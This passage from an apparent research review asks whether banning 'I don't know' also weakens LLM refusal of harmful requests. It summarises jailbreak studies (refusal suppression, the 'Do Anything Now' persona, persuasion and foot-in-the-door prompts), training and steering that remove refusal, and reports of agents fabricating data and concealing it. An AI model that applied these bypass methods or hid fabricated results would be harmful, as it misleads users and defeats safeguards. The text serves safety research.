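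Models given an option to abstain can also use it on questions they could answer correctly. When told never to abstain, Moon's models got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so an abstention rate of 91% must have eliminated many correct answers. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. A developer who adds this option should therefore also test the model on answerable questions and count how many correct answers it now withholds.

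A user's message can also forbid the model to say it does not know, and the developer can't remove that ban in advance. The developer can still tell the model to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this approach with three older OpenAI models on 50 items, ten of which were unanswerable questions accompanied by demands for a confident answer. Two of the models invented nothing, and the third invented something on 6% of the items. Ten questions are too few to show that such an instruction reliably overrides a user's ban, particularly in models that prioritize the latest instruction.

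## Whether pressure to answer also lowers refusal of harmful requests

Kumar's experiments show that many models stop admitting ignorance when a system prompt forbids it. A model that obeys such a prompt could still refuse harmful requests. No safety training opposes an instruction to name the capital of Ostrenia, a country that does not exist. An instruction to answer a harmful request has to overcome safety training, which developers have carried out much more thoroughly than training to admit ignorance.

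A direct test would give the same models both unanswerable questions and harmful requests, with a ban on "I don't know", a ban on refusing, both bans or neither. Apparently nobody has published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from studies of social pressure, of prompts that ban the wording of refusals, and of models that researchers retrained to comply.

Pressure can also change one behaviour while leaving a closely related one alone. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) gave AI agents research tasks with missing data. One prompt forbade them to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. In the first round, agents made up data in 12 of 21 cases both with and without this prompt, and the later rounds were similar. But over three rounds, they hid that they had done so in 13 of 63 runs with the prompt and 2 of 63 without it. The pressure seems to have affected whether agents admitted to inventing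 data, and hardly at all whether they invented it. The sample is small, and if repeated runs of a case tend to agree, the comparison is closer to 5 of 21 against 1 of 21, which could be chance.

### Banning the wording of a refusal

Refusal suppression is a jailbreak that tells a model not to use the usual language of refusal, such as apologies, disclaimers and words like "cannot". The model could still decline in other words, but these rules make the usual opening of a refusal less likely, and a reply that opens differently tends to continue as an answer. Refusal suppression is a standard example of competing objectives, and Wei and colleagues tested it on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023.

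Refusal suppression bans words such as "cannot" and "unable", which models also use to admit ignorance. Without them, it is harder to say either "I can't help with that" or "I can't find any such country", so the ban discourages abstention as well as refusal. It is less clear whether a ban on "I don't know" lowers refusal of harmful requests, even if refusal suppression does, because the model can still use all the usual wording of a refusal.

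Kirch and colleagues compared refusal suppression with other attacks by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. They tested the resulting prompts on five open-weight models and used the HarmBench classifier to judge which attacks succeeded. The table gives approximate ranks from their charts, with 1 as the most successful of the 32 to 34 prompt types shown for each model. The last column covers a variant that, judging by its label, uses the reversed rules that Wei and colleagues used as a control.

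| Model | Success rate over all attempts | Rank of refusal suppression | Rank of plain request | Rank of reversed rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 6 | 12 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 7 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 5 | 19 | 27 |

Refusal suppression ranked above the plain request on four of the five models, and above the reversed rules on all five. This agrees with the earlier finding that the content of the rules matters, not just the extra text. But ranks don't show the size of the effect. On three of the models, the median attack succeeded on only 6 to 12 of the 300 requests (2% to 4%), so a difference of a few ranks could easily be chance. On Llama 3.2, only three methods beat the plain request, and the best of them succeeded 14% of the time.

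The most successful attack also varied from model to model. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on unfamiliar attacks, but the features they detected still affected compliance. When the researchers used the best type of probe to shift activations towards predicted success, average compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%, and shifting them the other way reduced it to 4.8%.

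Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that all jailbreaks may share a feature their probes could not detect. But until someone finds one, we cannot assume that a result about refusal suppression also applies to a ban on "I don't know", even though the two instructions look alike.

### The ban in combination with other tricks

In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested refusal suppression on a larger scale, giving 16 models 630 questions about 76 types of crime. They never used it alone. One prompt also required the model to begin with a cheerful opening, another gave it the role of a screenwriter's assistant, and a third told it to forget all ethical restrictions. A fourth, the well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt, gave the model a persona without limits and told it to make information up instead of declining.

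Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the replies from 1 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 5 (detailed harmful information). These are average scores for eight of the models:

| Model | Plain request | Ban and fixed opening | Ban and screenwriting role | Ban and "forget ethics" | Ban, persona and invention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
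| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the ban were the main cause of the high scores, a model's score should be high in every column that includes it. That is roughly true of the first three models. On Llama 3.1 only the instruction to forget ethics had a large effect, and on Gemini 1.5 Pro only the persona did. For those two models the ban was at most a contributing factor. Some of the additions may also have hidden the ban's effect. For example, GPT-4o may have treated an instruction to forget ethics as an obvious attack.

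Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.0 in the last column, where the prompt asks the model to invent an answer. This would fit the idea that a made-up answer seems harmless. But the prompt also supplied a persona, and the same prompt hardly changed the scores of GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini. The score also does not show whether the answers were true, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging its own replies, though other judges gave similar patterns.

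Prompts that banned refusal had little effect on the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Both models were still vulnerable to the prompt-rewriting attack TAP, which brought their average scores to 4.6 and 4.7. Prompts that ban refusal had been public since at least 2023, so developers may have trained newer models to resist them. Models released after o1 and o3-mini may respond differently.

### Social pressure without a ban

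Users may be able to make refusal less likely without forbidding it. Tseng and colleagues also reworded the requests using persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority. This raised GPT-4o's average from 1.1 to 3.3, more than any of the bans did, although the figure takes the best of five attempts per question.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with much better controls in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, a Wharton School study. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total.

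| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment (the model first answers an easier request) | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Unity (the person asking is family) | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| Social proof (others commonly do this) | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Authority (a famous expert asks) | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 19% | 26% | +7 |
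| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 24% | 31% | +7 |

Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Another language model graded the replies as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two people.

None of these prompts forbade the model to refuse, so they are not compliance pressure in the sense used for Kumar's experiments. The scarcity prompt, which raised compliance by nine points, comes closest because its printed example indicates that the system is about to restart. Kumar's threat of shutdown lowered resistance to fabrication by only two points, but it was added to a ban on refusing that had already caused most of the drop.

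The control rates range from 19% to 57% for the same substances and models, a wider gap than any principle produced. The supposedly neutral wording of a request can therefore matter more than the persuasion added to it. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects also depended on how they wrote each prompt.

The average effect is also likely to be larger than it would be for requests that models almost always refuse. The researchers deliberately chose substances for which models sometimes complied and sometimes didn't. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying:

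$$\frac{0.513/0.487}{0.353/0.647} \approx 1.9.$$

Persuasion roughly doubled the odds that a model would answer. If it did the same for a request that models answer 1% of the time, the rate would rise only to about 2%. Nobody knows whether the effect on the odds is constant, but we can't assume a gain of 16 points for every kind of harmful request.

In an earlier study, the same group found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%, multiplying the odds of compliance by about five. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant but still vulnerable. These models' written reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, for instance with a remark that the user was flattering them.

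The comparison does not show that reasoning made the difference, because GPT-4o mini is also older and smaller, and the earlier request, to insult the user, was milder. Running the three newer models with reasoning switched off would be a better test. The study shows that some recent models answer requests they would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains ordinary social cues, with no encoding, persona or ban.

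### Why earlier compliance helped here

The commitment prompts are a version of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request makes agreement to a larger one more likely. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent seven models the same final request with and without four milder messages before it. For requests about illegal activities, the earlier messages raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 0.7% to 33.5%, while the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero.

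Kumar found no such effect on fabrication. The most obvious difference between the studies is that the earlier questions in Kumar's had true answers, while in the Wharton study the model first answered an easier request of the same kind as the one it might refuse.

The two cases may also differ more deeply, because whether a request seems harmful depends partly on who is asking and why. Four messages of apparently legitimate interest could change that impression and weaken the reason to refuse. But conversation about real countries gives a model no information about the capital of Ostrenia, so the reason to abstain remains as strong as before. If this explanation is right, earlier messages could lower refusal even if they didn't make the model more obedient in general.

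The earlier answers may also raise compliance simply by giving the model useful material on the subject. The reciprocity prompts are a rough test of this because, judging by the printed example, the user supplied a procedure for a related substance. Compliance with those prompts was only 24% to 31%, compared with 83% when the model had answered a related request itself. This suggests that the model's own previous answer matters, though the two sets of prompts differ in other ways.

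Consistency with past behaviour can't be the whole explanation. When Kumarappan and Mujoo asked for offensive content, the earlier messages lowered the success rate by 7.8 points on GPT-4o and 10.6 on GPT-5 Mini. Those conversations used a different script, in which the user claimed to be confused. The effect of a conversation apparently depends on its content as well as on whether the model has already complied.

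### Training a model to comply

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, changed the models themselves (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), whereas a prompt changes a model's behaviour for only one conversation. They then measured both harmful compliance and invented answers, so their study is the most direct evidence on how the two are related.

Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The model wrote four replies to each of 64 harmful prompts, and a judge model gave higher scores to replies that violated a safety policy more seriously. Training then compared each score $r$ with the average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of its group:

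$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s}.$$

Suppose three replies refuse and score 1, while the fourth complies and scores 5. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the refusals get −0.58 each and the compliant reply gets +1.73. Training makes replies like the fourth more likely and refusals less likely. The score measures how far a reply violates the policy, regardless of whether the reply is true.

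The researchers then asked the models about things that do not exist. They also measured compliance with harmful requests and used BabyBLUE's checks to count the harmful answers that were also valid. The table includes two further versions. For one, the researchers trained the models for 50 more steps, rewarding them for admitting what they could not do or know. For the other, they removed the refusal direction from the original model's parameters.

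| Version | Invented facts about nonexistent things | Complied with harmful requests | Gave valid harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, original | 60.8% | 23.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen, trained to comply | 98.8% | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, after 50 more steps | 78.8% | 73.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen, refusal direction removed | 75.5% | 68.7% | 53.8% |
| Llama, original | 16.0% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama, trained to comply | 97.0% | 80.7% | 66.4% |
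| Llama, after 50 more steps | 2.0% | 75.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama, refusal direction removed | 12.5% | 77.6% | 60.0% |

Training on harmful requests alone made both models invent facts almost every time. They also claimed to have completed actions they had no tools for. Kabir and Tiganj call this capability-blind compliance. The models seem to have learned something broader than answering harmful requests, perhaps closer to never turning the user down.

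General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, because both scored about as well on school maths as before. The researchers also trained models to imitate harmful answers. Those models invented facts more than 96% of the time too, but their replies were often confused, and Llama's score on school maths fell from 76.9% to 2.4%.

The additional 50 steps used only 16 training prompts, covering unavailable tools, impossible actions, false premises and questions that lacked necessary details. They removed almost all of Llama's invented answers but reduced its harmful compliance by only five points. On Qwen, they undid about half of the increase in invented answers and reduced harmful compliance by less than one point. Llama's final rate of invented answers, 2.0%, is well below the original 16.0%, which might be partly because it now declines questions it could answer. Asking it about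 real but obscure things would test this.

Removing the refusal direction more than tripled Llama's rate of harmful compliance but slightly reduced how often it invented answers. In Qwen both rates rose, so the two behaviours were less clearly separate than in Llama.

In this study, two behaviours that rose together could still change independently. Suppose a developer rewards the maths tutor for giving pupils forbidden answers until it never declines anything. It now tells pupils that 17 × 24 is 408, and it also names a capital for the invented country of Ostrenia. After a little more training, it says that Ostrenia does not exist but still gives away 408. If a single tendency to decline had controlled both behaviours, restoring it for Ostrenia should also have restored much of the tutor's refusal to give forbidden answers.

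When asked, the models trained by reinforcement learning still identified the requests as clear policy violations. An instruction to consider safety before answering reduced Qwen's average harm score from 5.0 to 1.0 and Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7. By contrast, Kabir and Tiganj describe the models trained by imitation as unresponsive to the instruction. This fits the imitation-trained Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but not the imitation-trained Llama, whose score fell from 4.9 to 2.5.

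The results come from two small models without repeated training runs, so the exact percentages might differ in a replication. They also concern changes to a model's parameters, which are much more forceful than a sentence in a system prompt. Most importantly, the experiment weakened refusal and found that abstention suffered, so it doesn't show whether weakening abstention also lowers refusal. To test this, researchers could reward a model for naming capitals of invented countries, with no harmful material in the training, and then measure how often it refuses harmful requests. The 50 additional steps are a partial test, because they restored much of the models' abstention without restoring refusal. But acquiring a habit of inventing answers might still weaken a model's refusal, even if removing the habit later doesn't restore refusal.

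## Whether "I don't know" and "I won't" share one mechanism

When Kabir and Tiganj trained models to comply with harmful requests, the models also stopped admitting ignorance. One possible reason is that abstention and refusal depend on some of the same internal mechanisms. If so, an instruction that suppresses "I don't know" might also make "I won't" less likely, even on requests the model has the knowledge to answer.

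A ban on admitting ignorance can lower refusal through a shared mechanism only if it changes the activations behind abstention, not only the wording of the reply. Those activations must also contribute to refusal, and the change must be large enough to turn a refusal into an answer. Interpretability research mostly concerns the link between abstention and refusal, and the most relevant experiments weaken abstention and then measure refusal.

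### Steering one behaviour and measuring the other

Itai and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of three reasons to decline: harm, missing knowledge and ambiguity. They computed each direction from 64 of their matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in an ambiguity pair might differ only in whether they give the year of a film that exists in several versions. They then added or subtracted each direction while the model responded to 128 new pairs of each type, and a judge model recorded whether the tested model declined.

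Without steering, Qwen3-4B refused every harmful request in the test. Subtracting the safety direction in the middle layers lowered its refusal rate, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The missing-knowledge direction had similar effects on questions about real and invented things.

Some directions also affected the other kinds of declining. When the researchers asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen3-4B's normal response was that it could not recall such a character. After they subtracted the safety direction, its output named Emily Lacey, who does not exist either. The question is harmless, so weakening the safety direction had removed an admission of ignorance.

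Itai and colleagues report an effect the other way, which the hypothesis requires. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction also changed how often the model declined in the safety tests. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on invented things but not safety refusal. Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce excessive abstention might unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. However, in all three of their printed examples of a cross-effect, the steered model invented an answer to a harmless question, so none shows this weakening.

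Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect, so the results can't come merely from disturbing the model. The results were nearly the same whether the model's written reasoning was on or off. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B but not on any large model. They also built the test prompts the same way as the prompts that defined the directions, so the effects might be weaker on ordinary questions.

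### What a cosine of 0.19 means

Itai and colleagues measured the overlap between directions with the cosine of the angle between them. For two arrows of length 1, this is

$$\cos\theta = \hat{r}_{\text{knowledge}} \cdot \hat{r}_{\text{safety}},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The most effective missing-knowledge and safety directions had a cosine of 0.19.

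In a simplified example with two numbers per activation, let the safety direction be (1, 0) and the missing-knowledge direction (0.19, 0.98). Suppose a harmful request lies at 10 along the safety direction, and the model refuses everything above 5. Subtracting 16 units of the safety direction, the strength Itai and colleagues mostly used, moves the request to −6, and the model answers it. Subtracting 16 units of the missing-knowledge direction moves it by only

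$$16 \times 0.19 \approx 3,$$

to about 7, and the model still refuses. Reaching the cut-off would take a strength of about 26. At 32, more than a tenth of Qwen3-4B's replies broke down in some settings, for instance into endless repetition.

The 10 and the 5 are made up, but the example shows why a small overlap might matter for some requests and not others. A borderline request at 7 would fall to about 4 and get an answer, while a request the model firmly refuses would hardly be affected.

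Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, give or take 0.02, so a cosine of 0.19 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the overlap may have nothing to do with declining. If both sets of declined prompts shared another property, such as unusual wording, that would also raise the cosine.

The two directions also come from different layers. The researchers picked the layer where each direction had the most effect, which was layer 19 for missing knowledge and layer 17 for safety. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers largely share the same coordinates, but a model may still represent a property along a slightly different direction two layers later. The arithmetic above ignores this. When Itai and colleagues compared the two directions within the same layer, the cosine was roughly zero or positive in every layer and relatively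 large in the middle ones, so some overlap seems real, but its exact size is uncertain.

### A larger overlap in matched prompts

Son and colleagues found far more overlap. Each of their 213 sets contains four prompts on one topic: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. They studied Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus versions they had fine-tuned to decline for both reasons. They kept only sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

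Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 0.19 and 0.70. Son and colleagues chose the layer with the highest agreement, whereas Itai and colleagues chose the layers where steering worked best. Itai and colleagues also used dissimilar prompts, comparing factual questions about invented things with instructions to do something harmful, while Son and colleagues used the same topics and templates for both kinds of declining. Matching the prompts removes irrelevant differences, but it may also blur the distinction between the two kinds. For example, a question about an invented person's phone number could raise privacy concerns as well as exceed the model's knowledge, in which case the knowledge direction would include some safety content.

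Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line halfway between the two and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39, so they describe the common part as dominant. But for arrows of length 1, both figures follow from the cosine $c$ alone:

$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

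The formula gives a "common part" of 0.71 even at $c = 0$, when the directions have nothing in common, and 0.77 at $c = 0.19$. The split therefore adds no evidence beyond the cosine, and a figure of 0.92 is weaker evidence of overlap than it seems.

Their probes provide more independent evidence:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge prompts | Knowledge prompts | 95–96% |
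| Safety prompts | Safety prompts | 82–86% |
| Safety prompts | Knowledge prompts | 81–86% |
| Knowledge prompts | Safety prompts | 58–63% |

A probe trained to detect safety refusals was also good at detecting abstentions, but a probe trained to detect abstentions was poor at detecting safety refusals. Guessing would score 50%.

This asymmetry complicates the hypothesis, because a ban on "I don't know" targets abstention. The ban could leave refusal unchanged if it affects only what is specific to missing knowledge, but it could weaken refusal severely if it affects the part the two share, since Son and colleagues think that safety refusal relies on this part more than abstention does. The probes don't show which part a ban would affect. Their accuracy also depends on the cut-off, not just the direction, so a knowledge probe might rank safety prompts quite well and still misclassify many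 of them.

Son and colleagues propose a "commit-then-specify" account, in which the model first commits to declining, through a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal, and then specifies the reason in later layers. On this account, a question about the capital of Ostrenia and a request for help with a burglary would trigger much the same commitment. The replies would diverge only afterwards, into "I know of no such country" and "that would be illegal".

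The results by layer fit this account. The two directions were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and the signal specific to missing knowledge became distinct only in the last layers. The researchers also identified the words that the final-layer directions make more or less likely. In the fine-tuned Llama, the common direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "sure" and "certainly", while the difference between the two directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

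Adding either direction generally made the models decline more of the answerable prompts, though the effect varied a lot between models. Son and colleagues never subtracted a direction on prompts that a model had declined, so their experiments don't show whether weakening the commitment to "I don't know" would also weaken the commitment to "I won't", or vice versa.

### Removing one direction at a time

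Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), removed the safety direction from Llama 3.1 8B. The model then refused 16% of harmful requests, down from 98%. It abstained on 88% of questions beyond its knowledge, up from 82%, a difference that could be chance. If both behaviours depended mainly on this direction, abstention should have fallen sharply too.

The cosine similarity between the safety and missing-knowledge directions averaged 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. Aaliyan concludes that the two behaviours do not depend on the same dominant direction. Itai and colleagues took a figure close to that maximum, 0.19, as evidence of a common component. Both conclusions can hold, since two directions can overlap slightly and still be mostly separate.

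The reverse test, removing the missing-knowledge direction and checking whether refusal falls, would be more relevant to a ban on "I don't know". Aaliyan's design included both tests, but removing the missing-knowledge direction had only a weak effect on abstention, even though a simple probe on the same kind of activations classified held-out questions perfectly. Because abstention barely changed, the experiment can't show what would happen to refusal if abstention failed.

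These results show no clear pattern by model family, though differences between families might explain some of the disagreement. When Kabir and Tiganj removed the refusal direction, Qwen invented more answers and Llama slightly fewer. The invented actress also came from a Qwen model. But Son and colleagues found about as much overlap in Llama as in Qwen, and Aaliyan found a cosine of −0.039 in a smaller check on Qwen3-8B.

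### Eleven kinds of declining

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of declining in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early Qwen 7B chat model. Six concern safety, policy or professional advice. The others include declining incomplete requests, requests for things the model cannot do, and questions that treat it as a person. Missing knowledge is not a separate category, so the study is only indirectly relevant to "I don't know" responses.

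The 11 directions were clearly different. In Gemma, most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding nearly any of them made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, as if each direction strengthened the same mechanism.

If one control can increase all types of declining, it may also be able to reduce them all. The researchers tested this by removing directions and counting how many refusals disappeared in a shared pool of prompts. The table gives six of their twelve results per model.

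| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Indeterminate requests | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing a direction for incomplete or impossible requests had little effect on Qwen and Gemma and a moderate effect on Llama. These categories are the closest to "I don't know", so this counts against the idea that suppressing one reason for declining disables the rest. The mixed direction, which came from all 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, removed most refusals. This suggests that the different kinds have something in common, but it does not show that suppressing only abstention would make a model lose safety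 refusal.

The general safety row shows a drop of at most 14.1% in the shared pool, which is hard to reconcile with another result from Joad and colleagues. They report that removing the safety direction made most safety refusals disappear, while the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The drop is also far smaller than the effects that Arditi and colleagues found. The results for removal may depend heavily on how researchers choose the prompts and layers.

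Joad and colleagues looked for the common part with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features active in many kinds of declining, and many others active in only one or a few kinds. The directions seem to be different mixtures of these features, which would explain why directions at a wide angle to each other can produce the same behaviour.

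The choice of direction did affect the reasons given for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for incomplete requests, its refusals of harmful requests usually stated that it did not understand them. With the direction for requests beyond its abilities, the refusals always cited its limitations. A model's refusal of a harmful request can therefore read like an admission that it is unable to help.

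Other work also suggests that these directions partly concern wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* identified an "I don't know" direction in Qwen3-1.7B that mainly predicts a stock opening about the model's knowledge cutoff, rather than tracking what the model knows in general. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing refusal components from Gemma 2 9B often replaced "I cannot" with a softer deflection. In one late-layer test on harmful requests, formal refusals fell from 100% to 75%, but three-fifths of the replies that changed were deflections. If two kinds of declining share only an apologetic opening, suppressing that opening could change how a model declines without making it answer.

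### Recognising that a question has no answer

A model may fail to detect that it has reason to abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how a model determines whether it can answer. Itai and colleagues summarise the result as follows: a circuit that makes the model decline is active by default, and features that indicate a known name suppress it. When those features activate by mistake, the model invents an answer. The Anthropic researchers could make the model decline or invent an answer by intervening on the circuit.

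Under this arrangement, the model answers a question about France because the familiar name switches the default off, while a question about Ostrenia should leave it on. Safety refusal seems to work the other way round, since harmful requests, unlike ordinary ones, move activations towards refusal. The two kinds of refusal could still share a final stage despite their different triggers, as in "commit-then-specify". Finding the default circuit doesn't show whether they do, or whether a written ban on "I don't know" switches the default off as a familiar name does.

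In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Models sometimes reply with a number anyway. In 11 open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction distinguished impossible maths and programming questions from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. Given one question of each kind, it ranked the impossible one higher about 94% of the time.

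That direction was nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the models detect the impossibility but that the signal does not reach the refusal mechanism. The separation was already present in models before instruction tuning, and tuning changed it little.

A model could recognise impossibility and harm separately and still decline both through one mechanism, so a low cosine between recognising a problem and deciding to refuse is not very surprising. Du and Hu therefore computed another direction by comparing impossible questions where the model noticed the problem with those it answered. This direction had a cosine of about 0.40 with the recognition direction but only 0.08 with the safety refusal direction, which is stronger evidence that the two kinds of declining are separate, at least for impossible questions.

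Du and Hu obtained the low figures after removing the variation that answerable questions have in common. Without that step, the average cosine between recognition and safety refusal was 0.24, and the highest was 0.78. They argue, reasonably, that the extra overlap mostly reflects topic and format, but the measured overlap still depends strongly on the method.

Their result also does not transfer directly to missing knowledge. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, whereas a model might fail to name the capital of a real country because it never learned it. Du and Hu warn against treating these cases as one category. They also tested questions whose answers were missing from a passage, but the models abstained on too few of them to measure reliably whether steering would stop them from abstaining.

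### When more truthful answers mean less refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found that two existing methods that make Llama 3 8B more truthful by altering its activations also raised the attack success rate on harmful requests. If inventing answers and answering harmful requests rose and fell together, that rate should have fallen.

They then built a single "hallucination direction" by training a small add-on to the model on questions paired with wrong answers. Positive steering pushed the model towards false answers and negative steering towards true ones. The table shows five of the seven steering strengths they tested.

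| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models into repeating common misconceptions. Refusal fell sharply as accuracy on it rose. Steering towards falsehood did not make the model comply more, but the results include only one positive steering strength, and refusal rates were already so low that a further fall would be hard to detect.

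Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads, the components of a model that move information between tokens. Some of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed most to refusal. When the researchers reduced how much the 20 heads with the most overlap contributed to refusal, attacks succeeded much more often. A change aimed at false answers could therefore also damage refusal.

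Another possible explanation is that negative steering made the model more willing to provide information of any kind, which would increase both truthful answers to ordinary questions and compliance with harmful requests. The table also doesn't include steering along a random direction of the same strength, so we can't tell how much of the collapse came simply from disturbing the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusal too, though much less. After full fine-tuning on harmless common-sense questions, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 9.2%. With a lighter method that trains only a small add-on, it rose to 2.9%. Mahmoud and colleagues propose to prevent this by protecting the features involved in refusal. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate those features from the ones associated with false answers in the same heads. At each training step, they take the proposed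 update $g$ and remove the part that would alter the protected features:

$$g' = g - \Pi(g),$$

where $\Pi(g)$ is the part of the update that lies in the space of refusal features. This is like ablation, except that it removes the direction from the training update and leaves it in the model.

With this protection, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0.6%, and average accuracy on the common-sense and similar tasks was 75.1%, close to the 76.4% of the lighter method without protection. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the attack success rate was 4.0% with protection and 55.2% with the lighter method alone. If training can improve a model's answers without changing its refusal features, the overlap in the heads can't be complete. Kabir and Tiganj's result agrees with this, since their extra training restored much of the models' abstention but almost none of their refusal.

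### From steering to a written instruction

In these experiments, the researchers changed activations or parameters directly, choosing the direction and strength themselves. None of the experiments tested a ban on "I don't know" or a request for a made-up answer. Subtracting 16 units of a direction shows what the model would do in that state, but a prompt might never produce that state.

A written ban changes activations in many ways at once. It might weaken the part that abstention and refusal share, or it might only make certain phrases less likely. It could even strengthen refusal if the model treats the ban as a sign of an attack.

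Researchers could test the hypothesis on an open-weight model by giving it the same harmful request twice, once with the ban and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference between the two activations, projected onto the common direction, would show how far the ban moves the model along it:

$$\Delta = \hat{r}_{\text{common}} \cdot (x_{\text{ban}} - x_{\text{neutral}}).$$

Suppose the ban lowers the refusal rate and $\Delta$ is −3. The researchers could add 3 units of the common direction back with the ban still in the prompt. Adding this direction raises refusal anyway, so they would also have to add the same amount to prompts without the ban and try other directions that raise refusal equally well. If the common direction reversed the effect of the ban and the others did not, that would be good evidence that the ban had worked through the shared part. If refusal fell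 while $\Delta$ stayed near zero, the ban would have to be lowering refusal in some other way.

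## Whether the model misses the harm or sees it and answers anyway

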